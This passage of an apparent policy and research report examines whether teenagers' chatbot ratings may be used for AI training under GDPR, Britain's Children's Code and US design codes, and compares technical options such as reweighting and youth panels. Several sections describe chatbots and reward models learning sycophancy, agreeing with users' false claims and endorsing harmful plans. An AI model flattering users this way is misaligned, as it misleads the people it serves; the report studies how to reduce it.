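Under the principle of purpose limitation, companies must collect personal data for specific purposes and can't later use it in incompatible ways. This matters for ratings because they have several uses. If a company tells teenagers that a thumbs-down helps it fix bad answers, it can't simply train a reward model a year later on everything they praised. It would have to show that the new purpose is compatible with the old one, taking into account the link between the two, the sensitivity of the data and the consequences for the teenagers. The EDPB notes that this compatibility test may be relevant to AI models but doesn't analyse it in the opinion.

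### Objecting to training

When a company relies on legitimate interests, Article 21 lets people object for reasons related to their own situation. The company must then stop using their data unless it has compelling grounds that override their interests.

This right belongs to the girl herself, so if her father controlled her training setting through a linked account, she would need another way to object, such as a request form.

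If turning off training counted as an objection, OpenAI's exception for rated conversations would be as hard to defend here as in New York.

The EDPB's suggested waiting period would make objecting easier only if, until the period ended, the company could still link the rating to the user who gave it.

### Erasure after training

Article 17 gives people a right to have their data deleted in certain cases, such as when they withdraw consent, when they object successfully or when the company used the data unlawfully. One ground covers data that a company collected from a child through an online service under Article 8, and people can still rely on that ground as adults.

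Even if a company deletes the girl's stored conversation, she may want to know whether anything about her remains in the model. The EDPB treats a model as anonymous only if the chance of extracting personal data from it, through a deliberate attack or ordinary questions, is insignificant. As with COPPA's definition of deletion, a reward model may well meet this standard, but a chatbot trained to imitate her conversation is more likely to fail.

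If a company trained a model unlawfully, regulators can fine it or order it to delete the data concerned. Where that isn't possible, they can order it to delete the whole dataset or the model, but the order must be proportionate. They can consider how much data was involved, what a remedy would cost and whether the company could retrain the model instead. The EDPB says that if a model is anonymous, unlawful training shouldn't make its later use unlawful. The American order against WW was stricter because it didn't depend on whether anyone could extract the children's data from a model.

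The GDPR can keep a minor's rating out of training, but once an anonymous model has learned from it, the minor has no right to make the company reverse what the model learned. Erasing her data protects her privacy but doesn't undo the rating's effect on the model. If a chatbot has learned from thousands of teenagers to take the user's side a little too often, that habit isn't information about any one of them.

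### Meta's plan for adults only

Meta's training in Europe shows how a large company and its regulator applied these rules. Meta relied on legitimate interests. In March 2024 it told Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC), its lead regulator in the EU, that it planned to train on adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts. The DPC raised concerns, and Meta paused the plan in June. The DPC then asked the EDPB for an opinion, which became Opinion 28/2024. On 14 April 2025 Meta announced a new plan to train on adults' public posts and their conversations with its chatbot, Meta AI, starting on 27 May.

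In its statement on the plan, the DPC (2025) lists the changes Meta had made, including clearer notices, a longer notice period, an easier objection form, and better filtering and removal of identifying details. The DPC didn't ban the training, but it required Meta to report in October 2025 on how well the safeguards worked.

Meta had limited its plan to adults from the start, so the exclusion of minors isn't on that list. Article 8 doesn't explain the limit, since Meta wasn't relying on consent. The most likely explanation is the balancing step of the legitimate-interests test. Children's interests carry extra weight there, so excluding minors' accounts made the plan easier to defend.

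Meta's exclusion of minors is therefore evidence of what the company considered legally safe, but it doesn't prove that European law bans training on minors' data. The exclusion does make it harder for another developer to claim that a general model needs data from young Europeans.

### The Cologne decision

Verbraucherzentrale NRW, a German consumer organisation, asked the Higher Regional Court in Cologne for an urgent order to stop Meta's training. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) reports that the court refused on 23 May 2025, four days before the training began. In urgent proceedings, the court looks only at whether a fact is more likely than not. Another law firm, Loschelder (2025), says the ruling is final, but that applies to the urgent request and doesn't rule out a full case.

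The judgment, which the consumer organisation has published, follows the three steps. The court accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest in building an AI assistant adapted to regional customs. It saw no sufficiently reliable alternative to training on large amounts of users' data. It found that users' interests didn't outweigh Meta's, mainly because the posts were already public and users had about six weeks to prevent their use by making them private or objecting.

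The court held that users had reason to expect AI training only for posts made from 26 June 2024, the date Meta had originally planned to start. For older posts, it found that the balance of interests favoured Meta because users could object.

Little of this reasoning applies to a rated chat, because a chat isn't public. Verbraucherzentrale NRW had also limited its request to the posts, so the court didn't decide whether Meta could train on conversations with Meta AI, even those of adults. These conversations are more important than the posts for preference training. The organisation had argued that Meta could train on the conversations alone, which it considered less intrusive than using the posts.

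Hamburg's data protection commissioner made an argument at the hearing that is more relevant to ratings. The commissioner saw a fundamental difference between AI that only improves an existing service and a separate model that anyone can use, and thought users were less likely to expect their data to go into the separate model. A teenager's thumbs-up in a chatbot could be used for either. If the developer also sells the model to other companies, the teenager has even less reason to expect her rating to go into it.

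### Minors in adults' posts

Excluding minors' accounts didn't keep all of their data out of the training data. The Cologne court acknowledged that adults, schools, nurseries and clubs post about children and share photos of them, and that these posts can end up in the training data. It took this into account but still ruled for Meta.

The objection form gives these children little protection. Only the account holder can keep a post out of the training data by objecting, and institutions such as schools couldn't object at all. If a school's public page names a 12-year-old who won a race, her parents can't keep the post out by objecting from their own accounts, but they could ask the school to remove the post or make it private.

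Some posts also contain sensitive information, such as details of a child's illness. Article 9 bans the use of such data unless an exception applies, and legitimate interests aren't an exception. According to heise online's *Cologne ruling*, the court thought that someone mentioned in another person's post would first have to "activate" the ban by asking for the data to be removed. The court was unsure about this and said that in a full case it would consider asking the EU's Court of Justice. The EDPB cites a judgment of that court which supports a stricter reading. If a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them, the ban covers the whole set, even if only one item is sensitive. This matters for a developer training on private chats, since teenagers write about their own health and their friends'.

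A second German court was more critical of Meta. PPC Land, a news site, reports that in August 2025 the Higher Regional Court of Schleswig-Holstein found that Meta's training inevitably includes minors' data from adults' posts. The court still refused to stop the training because the Dutch foundation that sued had waited too long to request an urgent order. The decision does not settle whether using minors' data is lawful.

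Excluding minors' accounts keeps out their ratings more reliably than it keeps out information about them, because only a user can rate an answer. If a mother pastes her son's messages into Meta AI and asks how to reply, the company receives his words, but any rating of the answer comes from her.

### Brazil's condition

In Brazil, the regulator itself required Meta to exclude minors. In July 2024 the national data protection authority, the ANPD, ordered Meta to stop using Brazilians' personal data to train AI or be fined 50,000 reais a day. One of its concerns was that Meta was using children's and adolescents' data without adequate safeguards. At the end of August the ANPD let the training resume after Meta agreed to inform users better and make objecting easier, but it barred Meta from using data from the accounts of people under 18 until it had decided the matter.

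Brazilian law requires companies to handle children's data in the child's best interest, whereas the European test weighs the child's interests against the company's. A developer that wanted minors' ratings to make its model flatter teenagers less, or give them safer advice, might satisfy both tests, but one that only wanted more data would find the Brazilian test harder to pass.

As in Europe, the dispute was mainly about social media posts. Neither case involved a company asking adolescents directly to judge a chatbot's answers.

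### The Digital Omnibus

The EU may soon write AI training into the GDPR. The European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's data and AI rules, in November 2025 (Rijo, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*, 2026). The Council of the EU announced on 21 October 2026 that member states had agreed their position on the data protection part (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). That part isn't law yet. Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027 and must then negotiate with the Council.

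According to Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, the member states want a new article stating that companies may rely on legitimate interests to develop and run AI. Companies would still have to weigh those interests against people's rights, and safeguards and the right to object would apply whatever the legal basis. Sensitive data would be allowed in training material only if it got there by accident. A company that found any would have to delete it or, if that wasn't technically possible, keep it out of the model's answers.

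Critics see this as far too generous. The privacy campaign group noyb, which had also filed complaints against Meta's plans, says in *AI* (2026) that the change creates "massive loopholes". *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reports that campaigners call it a blanket permission. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position, though Germany's main complaint was about trade secrets.

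The change would affect the 16-year-old's rating less than these reactions suggest. Developers already rely on legitimate interests, and the first step of the test is the easiest for them to pass. The new article would make it more certain that they pass that step. The balancing step would remain part of Article 6(1)(f) and would still give extra weight to children.

Another of the Council's changes could affect ratings more. Data with the identifying details replaced by a code would no longer count as personal data for an outside company that couldn't work out whose it was. Suppose a chatbot company removed the names and IDs from teenagers' rated conversations and gave them to another developer for its own use. If that developer couldn't identify the teenagers, the GDPR wouldn't apply to its training on their ratings, and they would have no right to object. A contractor handling the ratings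 on the chatbot company's behalf would still have to follow the GDPR.

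## Age-appropriate design codes applied to a rating button

Britain kept the GDPR's basic rules after leaving the EU, and it also has a code for online services that young people use. The regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), issued *Age appropriate design* in August 2020 and expected companies to follow it from 2 September 2021. The code, usually called the Children's Code, sets 15 standards.

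If a chatbot asks a 14-year-old "Was this helpful?" and trains on her reply unless she has turned a setting off, the design probably conflicts with several of the ICO's standards. The requirements below are the ICO's, but their application to the button is an inference, because the ICO doesn't appear to have ruled on such a case.

### Who has to follow the code

Parliament required the ICO to write the code, but a company that ignores it hasn't automatically broken the law. The ICO and the courts must still take the code into account, and the company will find it harder to show that it used children's data fairly. Fines for serious breaches of data protection law can reach £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

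The code treats everyone under 18 as a child. It covers most online services that children are more likely than not to use, even those designed for adults. ChatGPT and Gemini, which accept 13-year-olds, are almost certainly covered. An adults-only service, such as Claude, should concentrate on keeping children out. If a significant number get in anyway, the company must either follow the code or tighten its access restrictions.

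An age limit in the terms of service isn't enough by itself. Lewis Silkin's *ICO continues to show teeth when it comes to protecting children's data* (2026) describes a £14.47 million fine for Reddit, which banned children under 13 but had no age verification to enforce the ban.

The 15 standards cover the best interests of the child, data protection impact assessments, age-appropriate application, transparency, detrimental use of data, companies' own policies, default settings, data minimisation, data sharing, geolocation, parental controls, profiling, nudge techniques, connected toys and online tools. Companies must meet every standard relevant to their service.

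### Is training part of the service?

The standard on default settings is the biggest obstacle to training on children's data by default. A company may use a child's data only for what is essential to provide the service, and the child must turn on each optional use herself.

The chatbot had already answered the 14-year-old when it asked for a rating, so it didn't need to train on the rating to help her. The ICO says it will look "very carefully" at claims that a use of data belongs to the core service. A developer might argue that training belongs to it because no chatbot could exist without training, but that argument would also make training every future model part of the current service.

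The code allows a less private default if the company can demonstrate a compelling reason, taking account of the child's best interests. Improving a general model probably wouldn't qualify. Investigating a report of dangerous advice might, but staff can investigate a report without training a model on it.

OpenAI lists training as on by default for teenagers. If that default applies in Britain, it is therefore hard to reconcile with the code. Google appears to leave training off by default for teenagers, which fits the code better. But the code also says that children should have a separate choice about each optional use, and Gemini's Keep Activity setting doesn't offer one because it ties training to other features.

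### What one tap can cover

Under the data minimisation standard, a company may collect and keep only the data it needs for the parts of the service that a child is "actively and knowingly" using. A developer could reasonably argue that a girl who taps "Yes" is using a feedback feature, but it is harder to determine how much data that feature needs.

In the ICO's example, a map app may collect a child's location while she uses it to find her way, but must stop once she closes the map or arrives. By analogy, a child's tap on a rating button might cover the rating and the answer she rated, but not everything she wrote earlier. OpenAI's and Google's rules for rated answers allow more than that, so both seem to go too far.

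A child who rates a response also has to know how the rating will be used. A 14-year-old who taps "Yes" knows she is giving an opinion, but she may not know that she is helping to train a model.

A developer could solve much of this by asking a teenager separately whether the answer helped and whether the company may use that answer and her rating for training, with "no" as the default for the second question. The developer would have fewer ratings to use, and they might be unrepresentative. If 1 in 10 teenagers agreed, 1,000 ratings would shrink to 100, perhaps mostly from the chatbot's keenest users.

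### How to ask a 14-year-old

The code bans nudge techniques that lead children to provide unnecessary data or weaken their privacy protections. A bright "Yes, make me smarter!" button beside a faint "No" would probably break this rule, as would a reward for rating ten answers. A plain question with two equally prominent buttons is probably acceptable.

If a rating overrides an opt-out, even a neutral "Was this helpful?" invites the girl to give up a protection that she or her parent chose.

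The transparency standard calls for a short, clear explanation when a use of data begins. For 13- to 15-year-olds, the ICO recommends full privacy information in a suitable format, with a choice between text and video or audio. If they try to change a high-privacy default, the service should explain what will happen to their information and what the risks are. It should also prompt them to ask a parent or another trusted adult for help, and to leave the setting alone if they have concerns or don't understand.

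A child can't tell from "Was this helpful?" alone that her rating might be used for training, and a link to the privacy policy wouldn't be enough. A better version might read: "We'd also like to use this answer and your rating to train an AI that other people use. If you're not sure, choose no or ask an adult."

### Could training be in her interests?

The best interests of the child must be a primary consideration in designing a service. Companies may still pursue commercial interests, but the ICO thinks these are unlikely to outweigh a child's right to privacy.

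Children's best interests include more than privacy. The ICO's *What should our general approach be to handling children’s personal information?* also lists safety, well-being and the right to be heard. It encourages companies to ask for children's views when designing how they will use data, which it says gives them a chance to test products with young users. This guidance supports asking 14-year-olds what good advice looks like, but not collecting their opinions for training without their knowledge.

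The best argument for using her rating is that it might help other children. If young people's ratings improved a chatbot's advice about bullying, the benefit to others might justify a small loss of privacy. Under the code, companies may have to balance one child's interests against another's when they conflict. But the developer would need evidence that the ratings improve the advice, and it could still ask permission first.

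A separate standard bans using children's data in ways shown to harm their wellbeing. This probably doesn't rule out training on honest answers to "Was this helpful?". The main experiments on sycophantic chatbots involved adults, and none traced harm to minors' ratings.

Training on whether a child keeps chatting would be much harder to defend than training on her ratings. The ICO warns that features are likely to be unfair if they use children's data to exploit their susceptibility to reward, or if they make it difficult to stop. It relies on precautionary advice from the UK's chief medical officers, who called for more research but wanted companies to remove "addictive capabilities" in the meantime. A developer could run into this problem if it trained on 14-year-olds' conversations using a signal like Meta's prediction of whether a user will keep chatting.

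### Age estimates have a limited use

A developer can't give the 14-year-old these protections unless it knows her age or protects everyone. The code lets companies estimate age from how people use a service and use that information to give young people high-privacy defaults. But companies must tell users in advance and can't simply reuse the information for other purposes.

A developer could use an age prediction to keep a suspected minor's ratings out of preference training. It would have a weaker case for using the same prediction to label those ratings and study what teenagers like, because that isn't needed to protect them. A developer that wants to learn how 14-year-olds judge answers would be safer recruiting them openly and asking their age.

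### What the Snap investigation decided

Snap built My AI, a chatbot inside its messaging app Snapchat, on OpenAI's technology. It launched the chatbot for paying subscribers on 27 February 2023 and for all British users on 19 April. The ICO's *Decision of the Information Commissioner* (2024) shows how the regulator examined this chatbot, which many teenagers used.

| British users | Share aged 13 to 17 |
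|---|---|
| Daily Snapchat users, reported in May 2024 | about 14.5% |
| Daily Snapchat subscribers, March 2023 | about 25.5% |
| Daily My AI users, 1 March to 18 April 2023 | about 35.5% |
| Monthly My AI users, April 2023 | about 13% |

By these figures, teenage subscribers were roughly 1.6 times as likely as adult subscribers to use My AI on a given day during the early launch. If a developer judged a new chatbot by ratings from such a group, more than a third of the ratings could come from minors, even if minors later made up a much smaller share of its users.

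The ICO investigated Snap's risk assessments, which British law requires before a company uses personal data in ways likely to be high-risk. In its first four assessments, Snap said that the risks of My AI would be "compounded" for 13- to 17-year-olds, and rated the risk to them as high even after safeguards. But the first two listed no safeguards specifically for teenagers. In October 2023 the ICO provisionally found that Snap had broken the law, and proposed to stop the company from using British users' data for My AI until it produced a proper assessment.

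Snap said that the "high" rating was a mistake and should have been "medium". The ICO accepted this, but noted that the error had appeared four times without being corrected. A fifth assessment in November 2023 examined the risks to teenagers against each of the code's 15 standards and described specific safeguards. For example, Snap took the lower of a user's stated and estimated age and told OpenAI's model whether the user was under 18, so that it could respond more cautiously on sensitive topics. Parents could later switch My AI off.

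In May 2024 the ICO decided that Snap's new assessment met the legal requirements and took no enforcement action. Snap gave "improving the service" as one of its purposes for using the data and kept most chats until the user deleted them or closed the account. The ICO didn't assess whether Snap had a valid legal basis for using the data or whether it kept the chats for too long. It also made no finding on whether teenagers' chats or ratings could be used to train a model.

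The case therefore gives a developer a good idea of the paperwork it needs. An assessment of the rating button should consider the risks to a 14-year-old separately, describe what happens to her reply and explain why less intrusive alternatives wouldn't work. Even if the assessment does all this well, the ICO could later find the use of her data unlawful. Stephen Almond, the official in charge, called the investigation a "warning shot for industry" (ICO, 2024).

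### The 2025 act and newer guidance

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made part of the code's approach a legal duty. Under section 81, in *Part 5 Data protection and privacy*, companies designing safeguards for services that children are likely to use must consider how best to protect and support those children. They must also consider that children may understand less about the risks and have different needs at different ages. The duty took effect on 5 February 2026, according to LegalVision's *GDPR and Child Protection*.

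The ICO's *Using children's information*, updated in May 2026, says that companies already following the code are likely to meet this duty, so the act probably doesn't change what the rating button has to look like. But the act makes it harder for a developer to argue that designing for a 14-year-old is merely good practice.

Digital Policy Alert's *Data Protection Act (Code of Practice on Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making)* reports that regulations in force since 12 May 2026 require the ICO to write a code on AI and guidance on children's data. That code could settle whether training counts as an optional use that a child has to turn on.

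Heaton (2026), in *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?*, reports that ten AI developers, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, have made or promised changes after the ICO examined how they handle personal data. They will explain more clearly how they use this data for training. How a person can have their details removed from a trained model remains unresolved.

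Developers may learn more about ratings from another investigation than they did from the Snap case. The ICO is examining how TikTok uses children's information in the recommender systems that choose which videos people see, according to its *Children's code strategy progress update* (2025). These systems commonly learn from what people watch, much as a chatbot can learn from whether people keep talking. TikTok has appealed against a formal demand for information.

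The 5Rights Foundation, a campaign group, argues in *The Age Appropriate Design Code can protect children from AI harms* that the code can already limit harm from AI, but that no service fully complies with it.

### American versions of the code

California copied much of the British approach in a 2022 act, and Maryland, Nebraska and Vermont later passed design codes of their own. All four protect users under 18, while COPPA covers only children under 13. They also limit the use of a minor's data beyond the feature the minor is using. California's act, for example, bars a company from using a child's data for a new purpose without a compelling reason that serves children's best interests.

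| State | Signed | Start date in the act | Position in mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | September 2022 | 1 July 2024 | Blocked by a federal court, with the state appealing |
| Maryland | May 2024 | 1 October 2024 | In force, but facing a lawsuit |
| Nebraska | May 2025 | 1 January 2026 | Not yet in force |
| Vermont | June 2025 | 1 January 2027 | Not yet in force |

Maryland's act stays close to California's and requires companies to assess how their products affect children. Nebraska's concentrates on design features such as endless scrolling and on tools for parents. Vermont's adds a duty of care, which bars companies from using data or designing products in ways that cause minors foreseeable harms such as compulsive use. Training a chatbot to prolong teenagers' conversations could conflict with that duty, but training it on deliberate ratings such as "Yes, this was helpful"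 seems less likely to.

### Free speech and age checks

NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Google and Meta, challenged the California and Maryland acts under the First Amendment's protection of free speech. It argues that the acts force companies to give opinions about harmful content in the required assessments, and pressure them to restrict lawful material.

In August 2024 a federal appeals court agreed that the assessment requirement in California's design code act was probably unconstitutional, because it made companies judge whether children might see harmful content. The court sent the rest of the act back for further review. In March 2025 the trial judge blocked the whole act, partly because a service's content could determine whether the act covered it.

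California replies that it regulates what companies do with children's data, not what they publish. This argument is stronger for a rating button than for social media posts, because a rule that keeps a minor's ratings out of training unless she agrees would apply regardless of what she asked or how the chatbot answered. But in 2011 the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that restricted the use of doctors' prescribing records for marketing, and treated the restriction as a burden on speech. A developer could argue that limits on training data also burden what its model can output.

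The other main objection is that protecting minors requires companies to find out which users are minors. Age checks can collect more personal data than they protect, and adults may have to give up their anonymity. The ICO acknowledges this problem and advises against making identity documents the only option unless the risks really warrant it. Companies that can't establish users' ages reliably enough can instead apply the code's protections to everyone.

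California's act offered a similar choice, but the trial judge feared that companies would respond by limiting all users to content suitable for children. That concern hardly applies to the rating button. If a developer turned training off by default for all users, it would lose many adults' ratings, but adults could still ask the same questions and read the same answers.

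## Ways to use or leave out young people's judgments

A developer that asks young people's permission still has to decide what to do with the ratings they agree to share. It could leave the ratings out, give them less weight, or use them only to train a version for teenagers. It could also recruit a panel of young people or treat minors' complaints as reports of faults. The choice depends partly on whether minors should help train a general model, a question with serious arguments on both sides.

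### Arguments for leaving minors out

A 14-year-old is unlikely to understand how her rating changes a model, so she can't fully consent to its use in training. This objection is strongest when training is on by default, because nobody has asked her. It is weaker for a 17-year-old who has read a short explanation and agreed. Most adults don't understand preference training either, so requiring full understanding would rule out almost everyone's ratings.

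Young people can also understand the risks of sharing their data. In UNICEF's *Children’s perspectives on their best interests and AI*, some children worried that AI could steal their data but saw privacy as "almost a trade-off". Immaturity is a good reason to ask for consent clearly, involve the parents of younger teenagers and accept a refusal, but it doesn't justify excluding every 17-year-old who wants to take part.

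Training is also hard to undo, which matters if a girl regrets at 18 what she shared at 14. Her privacy is at greater risk if a chatbot was trained to imitate her words than if a reward model was trained on her rating. Ratings from thousands of minors could give a model a bad habit, but so could ratings from thousands of adults, and the developer can try to correct either with further training. The difficulty of undoing training is therefore a stronger argument against training on minors' words than against using their ratings.

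Companies also profit from ratings that young people give for free. The third version of UNICEF's *Guidance on AI and children*, published in 2025, adds material on child labour in the AI supply chain. Giving a thumbs-up takes a second and isn't much like a job, and adults aren't paid for it either. Unpaid rating is a more serious concern if a company pushes teenagers to rate as many answers as possible. But paying them wouldn't remove the concern, because judging answers for hours is work, and teenagers who need the money may agree to do more than they should.

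### Arguments for including them

Teenagers use these chatbots, so they are affected when adults decide what a good answer is. That gives them a claim to good answers, but not necessarily to a say in the reward used to train the models, since people can approve of things that don't help them. Their claim to a say is stronger if adults misjudge what young people need.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harmless to You, Hurtful to Me!*, found signs that adults misjudge which online remarks are toxic to young people. They asked 66 Chinese people aged 13 to 21 to submit toxic remarks they had received and to each check 300 texts that adults had labelled harmless. The study collected 5,092 remarks that participants considered toxic and adults didn't. Participants tolerated more from family and friends than from strangers, but when they found a relative's remark toxic, they tended to rate it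 as more harmful. An adult who doesn't know who made a remark can't take this into account.

The researchers looked only for remarks of this kind, so they didn't measure how often young people and adults agree. Other adults might also have objected to some of the remarks. Only five participants were under 16, while 35 were aged 19 to 21, and the older participants were more likely to call a remark toxic. The study therefore shows that adults can miss things, but it is weak evidence about 14-year-olds.

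Parents are also an imperfect substitute for young people. For *CAREBench*, a test of how chatbots handle risks to children, Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues (2026) had 30 parents judge chatbots' answers. Two parents compared each of 120 pairs of answers. They disagreed on 29.2% of the pairs and picked opposite winners on 17.5%. The panel included no minors, so the study doesn't show which parent a teenager would have agreed with. Research on young people's safety with generative AI often takes its definition of safety from adults and technical measures, according to an earlier review cited by Saha, Yu and Wang (2026) in *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK)*.

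### Does a click count as being heard?

Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child gives children who can form their own views the right to express them freely in all matters that affect them. Governments must ensure that those views receive due weight, according to the child's age and maturity. The convention binds states rather than companies, and the United States has not ratified it. But a joint statement published by ITU (2025), the UN's telecommunications agency, calls on businesses as well as governments to respect children's rights in developing AI. UNICEF's ten requirements for child-centred AI include ensuring children's inclusion and protecting their data.

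Collecting minors' ratings doesn't fulfill their right to be heard. A girl who taps thumbs-up is judging one answer, and nobody has asked her how chatbots should treat people her age. She can't explain her reasons, may not know that the company uses her opinion, and never learns what came of it. Training also counts each rating equally, so a 13-year-old who rates 50 answers has 50 times the influence of a 17-year-old who rates one, regardless of their maturity.

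Collecting clicks reaches more people than formal consultation, including teenagers who would never join a workshop or whose parents wouldn't sign a form. A company could reasonably use clicks alongside consultation, or discard them and consult young people in another way. If it discards them and doesn't consult young people at all, they have no say. According to UNICEF's *AI for children*, children "remain largely excluded from shaping the very systems that affect them".

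### Excluding all minors' data

A developer can exclude minors by removing the chats and ratings of every account it believes belongs to someone under 18 before selecting training data. Meta excludes minors' accounts from AI training in Europe. A related rule in OpenAI's *Under 18 API Guidance* bars companies that build products on its models from processing personal data from children under 13 unless they first arrange for OpenAI to retain none of it.

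Excluding minors is inexpensive and easy to explain to parents, but it loses information, especially on subjects such as school friendships. Replacing minors' judgments with those of AI judges wouldn't make the result neutral. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) fitted a reward model to the choices Google's Gemma model made when judging answers by Anthropic's written principles for Claude. Those principles discourage sycophancy, but the reward model still learned to favour it.

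Switching to another reward model may not help either. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) ranked demographic groups by how closely reward models' scores matched their opinions, and found about the same ranking across models. If one reward model represents a group badly, others probably do too.

Exclusion misses minors whom the developer mistakes for adults, and it does nothing about the flattery that adults reward.

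### Counting ratings for less, or checking them first

A reward model's training adds up a penalty for every comparison, and reweighting multiplies each penalty by a weight w:

total penalty = sum of w × (-ln P)

Here P is the probability that the Bradley-Terry formula gives to the rater's actual choice. Suppose adults' comparisons have a weight of 1 and minors' have a weight of w. If w is 0.25, four comparisons by minors count as much as one by an adult. If minors give a share m of the ratings, their effective share is wm/(wm + 1 - m).

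Suppose again that minors give 60% of the ratings on school friendships, and that 80% of minors and 45% of adults prefer answer A. Counting each minor's rating as a quarter of an adult's cuts minors' share of the total weight to 27%, but A still wins with 54.5%. A loses only if a minor's rating counts for less than one ninth of an adult's. If minors give 5% of ratings overall, counting each as a quarter cuts their share to 1.3%. A single weight for all subjects may therefore be too weak where minors give most of the ratings and make little difference elsewhere.

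Developers can also set raters' influence without knowing their ages. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, use raters' comparisons to estimate how common each set of preferences could be. Their method then gives each set influence in proportion to its share and limits how much a group can gain by misreporting its preferences. But it wouldn't reduce minors' influence below their share of the raters.

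Researchers often use reweighting for the opposite purpose, to serve a small group better. Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *PAFO*, tested it on two datasets in which groups of users had different tastes. On one, DSP, a reward model trained the ordinary way predicted the minority groups' choices correctly only 31.5% of the time, worse than a coin toss, because it had learned the majority's taste. Reweighting raised the figure to 72.7%, while accuracy for the majority fell from 78.8% to 76.4%. On the other dataset, accuracy rose for both the minority groups and the majority.

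Lowering minors' weight would make the reward model worse at predicting what they want, which is an improvement only where what they want is bad for them. Reweighting can also have side effects on small groups that an average hides. In experiments with simple prediction models, *Reweighting is not Harmless* (2026) found that reweighting lowered the rate of positive predictions for groups that had started with a higher rate, and that the effect was largest in small groups.

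A developer can instead weight individual comparisons, as *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) does for reward models. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend checking and reweighting preference data by whether the user's claim was valid, among other things. Such reweighting directly targets unwarranted agreement, regardless of who rewarded it.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out the smallest correction that stops training from increasing such agreement. When the user's claim is false, the developer changes each answer's score:

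corrected score = score - λ × A

A is 1 if the answer agrees with the claim and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the model can give only two answers, an agreeing one that scores 1.5 and a correction that scores 1.0. A penalty λ of 0.5 lowers the agreeing answer's score to 1.0, so training favours neither. The model keeps any sycophancy it already had, but training doesn't add more. When the team tested public reward models, agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of prompts with a false claim.

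*One Bias After Another* (2026) tried to correct reward models with a simple adjustment to their internal calculations, but the adjustment couldn't reduce agreement with wrong answers without also reducing agreement with right ones or causing other problems. *From Constitutions to Control* had more success by scoring answers on separate, readable criteria, including sycophancy, which it penalised. Three models' feedback on a text then depended less on whether the user liked the text, although some dependence remained.

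A quarrel between friends often involves no false claim to check. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which a model lists the people a conflict affects and judges whether each of them could accept a possible reply. Training then favours replies that the model judges acceptable to everyone over replies it judges unacceptable to someone. If a 15-year-old asks why her friend has stopped answering, the model would probably judge that the friend could not accept a reply that puts all the blame on the friend.

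Across four models, this method reduced the endorsement of harmful plans from 34.4% to 3.4%. In conflicts where Reddit users had judged the narrator to be wrong, the models' responses still favored the narrator 34.1% of the time, down from 75.0%. The method uses no human ratings, but a developer could use the same check to decide which thumbs-up ratings to keep. The check would require extra computing for each rating, and it could fail if the simulated friend is unlike the real one. It would also be a poor way to hear a girl's opinion, because her opinion would count only when a model's output agreed with it.

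### Youth panels

A developer can set up a youth panel by openly recruiting adolescents, with a parent's consent and the adolescent's own agreement (assent). The panel judges invented conversations, and adults can judge the same ones for comparison. The developer can use the panel's judgments as a reward in training, to test a finished model, or to help write the model's rules.

Solyst, Peng and colleagues (2025) show in *Investigating Youth AI Auditing* that teenagers can find faults in AI. With ethics approval, they held two-hour workshops for 17 people aged 13 to 17, who were paid $10 an hour. Participants tried to "break" an image generator, an image search and a search bar's suggestions. After a 15-minute lesson on bias, they tried again, then compared generated images and reported problems. The researchers asked them how harmful the output was, why, whom it could hurt and how to improve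 it. The teenagers drew on their hobbies, their identities and their knowledge of current trends. Because they gave reasons, their reports are much closer to what Article 12 describes than a thumbs-up is.

However, most participants were girls, most had some computing experience, and none of the tasks involved personal advice. The study also didn't use the reports to train a model, so it doesn't show that a panel would improve a chatbot.

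Panels may reward flattery less than ordinary users do. Shapira and colleagues suggest that people who rate answers to their own messages favour agreement more than independent raters do, because they often hold the mistaken beliefs those messages express. This is a conjecture, but it is a good reason to have panel members judge answers to other people's messages.

Paying panellists need not be expensive. If a panellist compares 30 pairs an hour and three people judge each pair, 10,000 pairs take 1,000 hours, or $10,000 at the workshops' rate of $10 an hour. The developer would also have to pay for recruitment, supervision and ethics review. A panel can't supply as many ratings as a popular chatbot's users, so it makes most sense for subjects that adults know least about.

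Requiring parental consent may exclude teenagers with trouble at home, who may depend most on a chatbot's advice. Some conversations are also too distressing to show a 13-year-old. *YouthSafe* (2025) collected real chat logs from 11 teenagers aged 13 to 17 and four young adults, but had adults label the risks. A company could also consult a panel for show and ignore its recommendations. Publishing them alongside what the company changed would make that harder.

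### A separate reward model or separate behaviour

A developer can make a reward model for one group by taking a model trained on everyone's ratings and training it further on that group's ratings. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) does this with the choices of raters from a single country, such as Chile or South Africa. A developer could use a reward model for teenagers to train a separate chatbot for them, without changing the answers adults receive.

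A developer can also use both groups' reward models to train one general model. A method called MaxMin-RLHF looks for the model whose score from its least satisfied group is as high as possible. Here is an invented example with three replies to the girl whose friend has stopped answering:

| Reply | Adults' score | Minors' score | Average if 90% of raters are adults | Lower of the two scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
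| Candid | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.76 | 0.4 |
| Soothing | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.54 | 0.5 |
| Candid but warm | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.7 |

The average favours the candid reply, while MaxMin-RLHF picks the candid but warm one, which both groups like fairly well. But only the gaps between a reward model's scores are meaningful. Adding 1 to every adult score wouldn't change which replies adults prefer, but the minors' score would then be the lower one for every reply, so MaxMin-RLHF would pick their favourite, the soothing one. The developer has to decide how to put the two groups' scores on the same scale, and that decision can determine which reply is chosen.

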